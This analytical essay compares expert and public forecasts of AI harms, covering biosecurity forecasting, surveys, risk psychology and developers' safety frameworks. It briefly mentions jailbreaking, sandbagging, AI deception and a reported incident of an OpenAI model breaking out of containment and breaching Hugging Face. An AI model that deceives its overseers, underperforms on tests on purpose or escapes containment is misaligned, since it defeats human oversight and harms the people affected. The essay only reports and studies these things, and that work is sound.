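Testers can check a forecast about what a model will be able to do. If an expert predicts that AI will outscore virologists on a test by 2030, testers can give models that test. Forecasts of harm can rarely be checked this way. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic barely favours the first estimate over the second, and it would take about 250 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. Safeguards make checking harder still, because a catastrophe they prevented looks the same afterwards as one that was never likely.

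Conditional forecasts are meant to connect the two kinds. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity panel put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to diagnose problems with laboratory experiments. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

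Most participants expected AI to match expert virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities with internet access, while o3 scored 43.8%.

The panel's answers, taken literally, meant that the risk estimate should now rise fivefold. But later in 2025 the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys differed in their participants and slightly in their definition of an outbreak, so the matching forecasts could be a coincidence. Perhaps the first panel assumed that a model with such a high test score would also be good at practical laboratory work, and later forecasters no longer believed this. A developer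 shouldn't treat 1.5% as the established risk when a model scores highly on the virology test.

Unusually, participants in the second survey could compare one of their forecasts with an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while the others also had AI models from the summer of 2025, several without their biological safeguards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast was for 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people in the internet group and four in the AI group.

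The trial had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and today's models are much stronger than those it used. It showed that the forecasters had expected too much of the models of the time, but their forecasts of harm hardly changed. Among the 65 who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their outbreak estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%. They therefore considered laboratory skill relevant, but only one of several things that determine whether an outbreak happens.

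GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts capability results into a range of expected annual deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers. Five superforecasters and six subject experts gave their own estimates for comparison. This kind of calculation lets critics dispute one assumption at a time, but GovAI acknowledges that the assumptions still need better evidence.

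### How earlier forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The AI results stand out in *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of those answers. Specialists had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores AI reached on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

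Later panels have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In spring 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

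A low forecast can also reflect the rules for settling the question. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved when the panel considered them in 2025. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute accepting a solution, which it does only after waiting at least two years from publication. AI's help counts as substantial only if five specialist mathematicians would agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. Some forecasters may have given a low number because of these conditions, whatever they thought of AI's mathematical ability.

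The tournament and the later panel both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. One such surprise would be weak evidence of bias, since events given a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, but forecasters' revisions also suggest that they underestimated the pace of progress. If forecasts are unbiased, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that AI models largely drafted and human researchers checked, instead describes a general shift towards earlier dates. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two rounds held a year apart. Part of the instability comes from the questions, since changes in wording alone can move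 the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Not every forecast of AI progress has been too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took a survey about 2025 were about right on test scores and underestimated only how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Forecasts of the laboratory trial were wrong in the opposite direction. Participants in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

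These cases suggest that experts tend to underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests and may overestimate how quickly a high score will change what people can do. The evidence for the overestimate is weaker because it comes mainly from one small trial. The underestimate gives developers a reason to prepare tests well before experts expect to need them. It doesn't justify scaling up experts' probabilities of catastrophe, because an expert can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about the danger, or the other way round.

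### Which experts to ask

Most AI researchers don't name catastrophe as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of people who had recently written papers on AI. It analyses 4,260 responses, mostly from universities. In answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote a response, which O'Donovan and colleagues categorised by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction, accounted for 3.4%.

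The 3% figure measures which worry researchers name first rather than how probable they think extinction is. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction might still name misinformation because it is happening now. The survey also counted related fears separately, with another 4.0% worried about aligning or controlling AI and 1.0% about people losing power to it. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and notes that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case. Some may have meant biological weapons and others cheating by students.

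The results also call for caution because the response rate was only 7.6% and the answers date from mid-2024, when AI models were much weaker. About 5% of respondents who thought human-level AI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for probabilities of disaster at all. They argue that such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are, and treat them as if they had special access to the future. The Delphi study avoids part of this problem, because its experts could spread their points over several outcomes and explain their reasons. A developer also still has to decide how much to spend on testing for biological weapons, and refusing to state a probability only leaves the assumption behind that decision unstated. The objection is stronger against headlines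 that reduce researchers' divided views to one number.

Knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. In the laboratory study, virologists made the least accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 40% of the AI group would succeed, compared with 16% for superforecasters and an actual rate of 5.2%. The groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant, but one possible explanation is that people with years of laboratory experience forget how hard the work is for beginners. Specialists forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, although both groups underestimated it.

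People inside AI companies know about unreleased models, but they also have products to promote, so forecasters have to decide how much weight to give their claims. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading companies. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested that a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics might be a year and a half away. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, gave this remark more weight than anything else and put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%, twice the median.

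A developer therefore needs different people for different parts of a threat model. Virologists can identify the steps where beginners fail, and AI researchers can judge whether a model is likely to become good at them. Trials with novices provide better evidence than either group's judgment of whether the model's help works. Superforecasters are useful for combining this evidence into a probability, as long as someone keeps them informed about the latest models.

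Experts disagree widely about AI, and their professions explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. The median forecast that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of experts said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Forecasts of harm are proportionally further apart. In the second biosecurity survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

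In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks, so track records did not help settle whose long-term forecasts to believe. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. In the biosecurity survey, forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions.

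## How far the two lists differ, and why

A public ranking and an expert forecast may differ because the respondents were different people or because they were asked different questions. Some researchers have ruled out the second explanation by asking both groups the same questions.

### The same questions for both groups

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States in the summer and autumn of 2024. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The public was also more likely to be extremely or very concerned about job loss (56% to 25%) and the loss of human connection (57% to 37%).

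The experts were at least as worried as the public about some risks. Seven in ten were highly worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI, slightly more than the public's 66%, and 55% of each group was highly worried about bias. Both groups were more afraid that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used a more detailed questionnaire. Its 71 scenarios described what AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. The researchers recruited 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value (whether the development would be good or bad). The researchers converted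 the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood (experts / public) | Risk (experts / public) | Value (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| makes society lazy | −4 / 27 | 10 / 38 | −27 / −36 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
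| prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −59 / −33 |

Both groups expected AI to destroy many jobs and rated the risk about equally, but the public thought this would be bad, while the experts were close to neutral and even saw some benefit in it. Both groups thought loss of control would be bad, but only the public thought it more likely than not. A survey that asked only how worried people were would have found similar gaps on both issues and missed that the groups disagreed about how bad job loss would be and how likely loss of control was.

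The experts were more worried than the public about criminal misuse and about AI that favours certain groups. Across all 71 scenarios, though, their average ratings were higher than the public's for likelihood (25 to 13) and benefit (15 to −5) and lower for risk (19 to 35). The two groups still put the scenarios in a similar order, with correlations between their average ratings of 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value (1 would be a perfect match). Much of the gap is therefore in general outlook rather than in which developments they consider worse.

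Each expert rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each scenario, which implies a margin of error of roughly ±25 points. The gaps of 42 points on the likelihood of losing control and 36 on the value of job losses are probably real, but the 11-point gap on the likelihood of job losses may be chance. The public also rated the destruction of humanity as less bad (−43) than AI supervising their private lives (−51), so the ratings look more like quick reactions than considered judgements. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the survey took place in early 2023, so the results reflect opinion shortly after ChatGPT appeared.

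Brauner and colleagues also examined how people weigh risks against benefits. Perceived benefit influenced a person's overall view of AI about three times as much as perceived risk among experts, and about twice as much among the public. When the researchers compared scenarios instead of people, risk counted almost equally in both groups (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), and experts gave only somewhat more weight to benefits than the public did. This second result weakens the case for reading the first as a sign that experts pay too little attention to danger.

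In a third comparison, the research centre Imagining the Digital Future asked Americans and a non-scientific sample of technology experts about AI's effects by 2040. Privacy was the top concern of both groups. More of the public than the experts were pessimistic about employment (55% against 43%), but far more of the experts were pessimistic about wealth inequality (70% against 37%). The two groups may therefore be worried about the same economic change, with the public thinking about pay and the experts about who will own the gains.

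### Matching the public's fears to the expert forecasts

No survey has put the experts' full list of risks to the public. The closest substitute is to match the fears in Anthropic's survey with the risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Both studies date from late 2025, before fear of losing control of AI rose in 2026.

| Public fear | Americans at least somewhat worried | Nearest expert risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations |
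|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% | Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Cognitive dependency | 56% | Overreliance and unsafe use | 5–10% |
| Misinformation | 52% | False information | 5–10% |
| Terrorism | 25–50% | Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| AI "going rogue" | 25–50%, below terrorism | AI misalignment | 9% |

Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users. The experts' figure for it rises to about 17% without new protections.

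The expert order only partly reverses the public order. Weapons move from near the bottom of the public list to the top of the expert list, but the risk most similar to job loss stays close behind them. Cognitive dependency falls furthest. Overreliance came 20th of 24 in specialists' severity ratings, but eighth when all panel members chose the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts' concerns may include something the severity scale didn't capture.

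The table can't show how much more or less the experts worry than the public, because 64% is a share of people and 11% is an average probability. A catastrophe in the Delphi study also doesn't have to resemble what survey respondents fear. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to rate severity by whichever type of harm would reach the highest level, so a wave of unemployment could count as catastrophic through financial losses alone. If two million workers each lost $50,000 a year, the total would reach the $100 billion threshold within a year.

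Some of the matches are also loose. The Delphi category of overreliance covers emotional attachment to chatbots and misplaced trust in an emergency. Cognitive dependency may fit better under a separate category, loss of human agency, which includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The "false information" category covers falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, which is only part of what people may mean by misinformation. Deliberate propaganda falls under "disinformation and influence", which 22% of the panel named among their top three concerns.

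### Where the wider gap lies

Most of the evidence doesn't fit the usual account that the public worries about everyday harms while experts worry about catastrophe. The AI experts in the Pew Research Center survey worried most about inaccurate information, and the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk less often than misinformation or jobs. The specialists in the Delphi study did worry about catastrophe, but they saw many possible sources of it.

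In a rough comparison, the Delphi results only partly match what developers treat as grounds for stronger safeguards. The panel gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Two of them (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) overlap with the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, which has none for the other three: power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The panel's most common personal concerns were similarly mixed. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (27%) and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth (22%), but the rest of the top five were power centralisation, disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality.

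On several risks, the experts and the public are closer to each other than either is to the developers' thresholds, but this doesn't prove that developers have chosen badly. Saeri and colleagues argue that power centralisation and inequality grow out of market structure, which safeguards on a model can't fix. Asking a model questions before its release can't measure these risks well either. The thresholds may be narrow because few catastrophic risks suit this kind of test.

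That defence is weaker for misinformation, because testers can check whether a model states falsehoods or helps someone write propaganda, and Anthropic already runs tests of influence campaigns. Misinformation is therefore the clearest example of a risk that the policy's thresholds leave out even though the public, AI researchers and risk specialists all worry about it and testers can at least partly measure it.

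Job loss is different because experts disagree about it. People who build or study AI systems tend not to worry much about it, while the Delphi panel of risk specialists gave the broader category that includes it one of the panel's highest figures. In 2025, developers' thresholds for AI escaping human control were closer to the specialists' view than to the public's, though the autumn 2026 polls suggest that the public has since moved towards both.

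### Dread, control and fairness

Psychologists studied gaps of this kind long before AI. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues began the psychometric study of risk, which uses rating scales to learn what makes a hazard feel dangerous. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether people can control the danger, how new the hazard is and whether it could kill many people at once.

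Ratings of many such qualities rose and fell together, so the researchers could combine them into a few factors. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes the two main ones. The first, dread, covers lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier laypeople judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed the number of deaths per year more closely.

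Nuclear power is the best-known example. Two lay groups, members of the League of Women Voters and college students, ranked it the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. The same lay groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in a typical year, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain their ranking. They ranked it first because they were thinking about an atypical year. However, the comparison included only 15 experts. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed this and similar studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) and found little evidence that experts' risk judgements were more accurate.

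The theory seems to make the wrong prediction for AI. A machine that escapes human control is new, poorly understood and potentially fatal to everyone, so according to the theory it should frighten people more than unemployment, yet job loss topped Anthropic's list. The German survey suggests an explanation. Its public participants rated the risk from uncontrollable AI slightly above that from job losses (57 to 49) but thought job losses much more likely (46 to 18). A general question about worry combines these two judgements, so the more familiar harm can rank higher because it seems more likely.

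Control also seems to matter in less extreme cases. The public saw far more risk than experts did in AI that flies aeroplanes (37 to −13), drives cars (36 to −11) or decides on medical treatment (46 to 13). In each case people would hand over a decision their safety depends on. But Brauner and colleagues didn't ask about dread, control or fairness, so this is an interpretation of the pattern, not a test of Slovic's theory.

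General feelings about AI affect the ratings too. The public gave "AI creates many jobs" a risk score of 29, although most people would welcome the outcome. Slovic and others call this the affect heuristic. People who like a technology tend to judge it more useful and less dangerous than people who dislike it do. In experiments, telling people that a technology had great benefits led them to rate its risks lower, even though they had learned nothing about the risks. Experts do this too. Perceived risk and benefit were negatively correlated in both German samples, but much more strongly among the public (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30).

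### Exposure, news, trust and self-interest

Personal stakes explain part of the gap over jobs, because people who expect to benefit from a change in the labour market find it easier to be neutral about it. In the Pew Research Center survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

People with more exposure to AI worry more about some risks and less about others. In Anthropic's survey, worry about job loss rose with education. It was nearly ten points higher among Americans with postgraduate degrees, whose work overlaps more with what AI can do, than among those who had not studied beyond high school. But 46% of people who used AI at work every day worried about cognitive dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. Using AI may reassure people, or people who were never worried may be more willing to use it, and the survey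 can't show which. Teachers are an important exception to the link between using AI and worrying less. In Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to report having seen people's thinking skills decline.

People also worry more readily about failures they can see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans realistic scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of problems that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as how a developer collects its data. This may be why the public and experts agree so closely about inaccurate information, because anyone who uses a chatbot can catch it making a mistake. Few people will ever see a model help someone grow a pathogen, so the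 public has to rely on specialists to know whether one can.

For such hidden dangers, most people depend on the news. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) shows how news coverage can make a forecast more frightening. It gives one-in-five odds that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions", but in the Delphi study, financial losses alone could also have counted. The article also mentions that an OpenAI model had broken out of its containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face the week before, which gives readers a vivid event to associate with the odds.

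It is less clear how much such coverage changes the public's ranking. Research summarised by Brauner and colleagues found that three decades of AI coverage in the *New York Times* were more positive than negative, and that headlines became more negative after ChatGPT's launch. Neither finding shows that the news caused people's fears, since reporters may also have been responding to them. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi provide stronger evidence that headlines can raise concern about catastrophe, but participants remained more concerned about immediate harms.

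Distrust of AI companies explains less of the gap than it might seem to, because the experts in the Pew Research Center survey were nearly as distrustful as the public. Fifty-five per cent of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The split among experts was larger, with 60% of those at universities lacking confidence, compared with 39% of those in private business.

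That split could arise because industry experts know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or because they depend on the companies they are judging. Slovic and two colleagues found a similar split among toxicologists in the early 1990s. Those who worked in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those at universities did.

Experts' self-interest may be more visible where a rule would make their own work harder. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. Support was 31% among practitioners and 4% among the public. Loakman and Lin point out a potential conflict of interest, since quicker access to data can help practitioners' careers. Their volunteers weren't a representative sample, and even among practitioners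 64% were opposed.

Experts can also be biased towards alarm. Someone who has spent years studying AI catastrophes may have chosen that career because they already thought catastrophe likely. A panel's gender balance can matter too. In the Pew Research Center survey, 53% of male experts but only 30% of female experts were more excited than concerned about AI. Men made up 78% of the experts in the German survey and 68% of the Delphi panel. The "expert view" a developer gets therefore depends on whether it asks AI engineers or risk specialists, and on the mix of men and women among them.

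### Are public fears mistakes?

Legal scholars and psychologists in the United States have argued for decades about what a government should do when the public and experts disagree about risk. The same arguments apply to a company deciding what to test.

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued for insulating risk decisions from public alarm. *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) describes how frightened voters push Congress into strict laws, which regulators apply with very cautious assumptions, and the results then cause more alarm. His best-known example is a New Hampshire waste site that was already mostly clean. Removing the last of the contamination cost about $9 million and would have made the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced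 civil servants to compare risks across government and move money to where it would save more lives.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a psychological explanation for such spending. People think an event is likely if examples come easily to mind, and strong emotion makes them focus on the outcome and neglect its probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that Sunstein cites, people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the possible loss was $20 in cash, the amounts were $1 and $18, much closer to what the odds justify. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein concludes that a democracy should respect people's values but not their factual mistakes, and he recommends cost-benefit analysis as a check.

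Slovic argues that experts' figures also depend on value judgments. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer by deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous by deaths per worker. Both figures are accurate, and choosing between them means deciding whether output or miners matter more. On this view, people who care about consent, fairness and the chance of a disaster are using a broader definition of risk, and experts who count only deaths have left something out.

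Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, went further with Slovic and two other colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a critique of Sunstein. They argued that people's cultural commitments shape which factual claims they believe. For example, someone who values equality and distrusts big business will more readily believe that industry is dangerous. If so, one can't separate values from mistakes as neatly as Sunstein proposes, and experts who override public fears may also be overriding a view of how society should work. In a later study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that people with the most scientific knowledge were the most culturally divided over climate change, but not the most worried about it. More information alone might therefore not lead people to agree.

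Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that a false belief is still false when culture produces it. A group's values may explain why its members think a safe product is deadly, but they don't make it deadly, and people who act on the belief may come to harm. This seems right for claims that someone can check. But many claims about AI can't yet be checked, so it isn't obvious whose belief is wrong.

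There is also less division over AI for Kahan's theory to explain, at least so far. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the leading fear of both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Party isn't the same as cultural outlook, but the two usually go together on climate change, where the parties are far apart. Since both parties share the fear of job loss, a developer can't dismiss it as one political side's view.

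The public's fear of job losses doesn't look like a simple error either. The German experts expected AI to destroy many jobs at least as strongly as the public did, so correcting the public's facts would not have closed the gap. Loss of control is closer to the kind of dispute Sunstein has in mind, because the public and the experts disagreed about how likely it was. But anyone who tried in 2023 to persuade the public of the experts' view would have had to explain why, two years later, a panel of risk specialists gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The two groups of experts answered different questions, so the panel's estimate doesn't refute the earlier view, but it does show the risk of treating one group's opinion as the correct answer.

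The experts' measures have also broadened since Slovic's early work. The Delphi severity scale covers rights, democracy, privacy and discrimination as well as deaths and money. It still doesn't account for whether people agreed to take a risk, which matters because many people never asked for AI.

### Facts, values, time and who pays

The disagreements over AI fall into four kinds, and a developer can settle only some of them with tests.

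Some of these disagreements are about facts. Long-term studies could answer whether heavy use of AI weakens people's thinking, and testers can at least investigate whether a model will deceive its operators. Experts are divided on deception. In the Delphi study, some argued that AI models have no goals of their own, while others said that deceptive abilities were already well demonstrated. Better evaluations are most useful for this kind of dispute, because a clear result gives both sides a reason to change their minds.

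Other differences are about values, and the German ratings of job losses are the clearest example. Two people can agree on how many jobs will be lost and still disagree about whether cheaper services make up for the losses. A test could improve the estimate of how much work a model can do, but it couldn't settle what a career is worth. A developer that treats a high score on office tasks purely as an achievement has already taken a side in that disagreement.

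Some disagreements that look like disputes about facts come from different time horizons. The Delphi panel looked five years ahead, the German survey looked ten years ahead, and Imagining the Digital Future looked to 2040. Anthropic's question about worry had no date, so a parent could have answered with a child's whole career in mind. The choice of date can change a forecast greatly. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 0.35%, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave human extinction from AI, a much worse outcome, about a 3% chance by the end of the century. A short horizon also gives sudden disasters more weight than slow ones, since an attack can happen within five years while a gradual loss of skills may take a generation to show.

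The last kind of difference concerns who bears the harm. The German experts thought AI would destroy many jobs but doubted that it would threaten their own careers (−28 for likelihood). The Delphi panel rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, general-purpose AI developers as moderately or highly vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable to most risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, compares this with aviation, where the public is exposed to the danger and engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. But airlines operate under binding standards and can be liable for a crash, while the equivalent rules for AI are new or missing. A developer that sets its own release threshold therefore decides how much risk other people bear, and forecasting that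 risk more accurately doesn't mean they have consented to it.

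## How developers turn threat models into tests

A developer has to decide which risks to test for before it can set a release threshold for any of them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use their frontier safety frameworks to explain how they decide. OpenAI checks each risk against five written criteria. Google works backwards from the ways a model could lead to severe harm. Anthropic describes the abilities that worry it most but leaves the choice of tests for later.

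The companies revise these documents often. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and Anthropic published version 3.4 of its policy in July. OpenAI was still using version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, when it classified a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. It had announced a rewrite in August because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

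### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI puts a capability in a Tracked Category, and measures it before each release that the framework covers, if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

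- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in harm above the line.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that type of actor using existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
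- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It studies five other capabilities as Research Categories, which don't meet all the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

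None of the criteria concerns probability. A plausible path is enough, so disasters with a one-in-five chance and a one-in-10,000 chance can both qualify. The expert forecasts of catastrophe may influence OpenAI's judgement, but its procedure does not require OpenAI to use them.

### From a threat model to a test result

In OpenAI's threat model for biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would provide. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole production process through connected equipment without human intervention.

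To turn this threat model into a test, specialists divide the making of a weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They write questions for each stage, including questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Testers also check whether the model can act for the user, for example by ordering materials online.

Before testing, OpenAI sets a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Its testers then try to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker could, using a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats even this result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

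The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether a high score means the model has crossed the threshold. Before deciding, it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

Developers can also tighten controls when they are unsure whether a model has reached a risk threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the classification about three weeks later (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

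### Biological weapons and job loss under the same criteria

OpenAI tracks biological weapons but has no category for job loss, the most common fear in Anthropic's survey. Applying the five criteria to both harms shows where they differ. The entries for job loss are interpretations of OpenAI's wording.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes: a model supplies expert advice that a novice lacks | Passes: a model does the work and employers cut staff |
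| Measurable | Passes with doubts: tests cover knowledge better than practical success | Mostly fails: tests show what work a model can do, not whom employers will dismiss |
| Severe | Passes: an epidemic could kill thousands | Unclear: lost wages may or may not count as economic damage |
| Net new | Passes: novices could not do this with the tools of 2021 | Probably passes: employers could not replace so many kinds of worker so cheaply |
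| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes: nobody can undo the deaths | Probably fails: losses build up over years and governments can respond |

Biological weapons meet OpenAI's criteria less easily than their place at the top of every framework suggests. Governments built such weapons long before AI, so the harm counts as new only because OpenAI includes old harms that a different type of actor can now cause. A test of knowledge also doesn't necessarily "closely track" the chance of an attack. AI had outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions but didn't measurably help the novices in Active Site's trial.

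Whether job losses count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition can depend on whether one subtracts other people's gains from the workers' losses. If four million people, about one American worker in 40, each lost $50,000 in wages over a year, the total would be $200 billion, enough to meet the definition. But customers might pay lower prices and shareholders might earn higher profits, so national income might not fall at all. The German experts and the German public disagreed about much the same question when they rated whether large job losses would be good or bad.

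Job loss is furthest from meeting the criteria for speed and remedy. "Instantaneous" presumably refers to harm that arrives before anyone can respond, rather than to how soon a dismissed worker feels the loss. Governments can pay unemployment benefits, fund retraining or change taxes while jobs are disappearing. This reasoning would be weaker if AI displaced workers much faster than earlier technologies did, or if governments had the means to respond but didn't use them.

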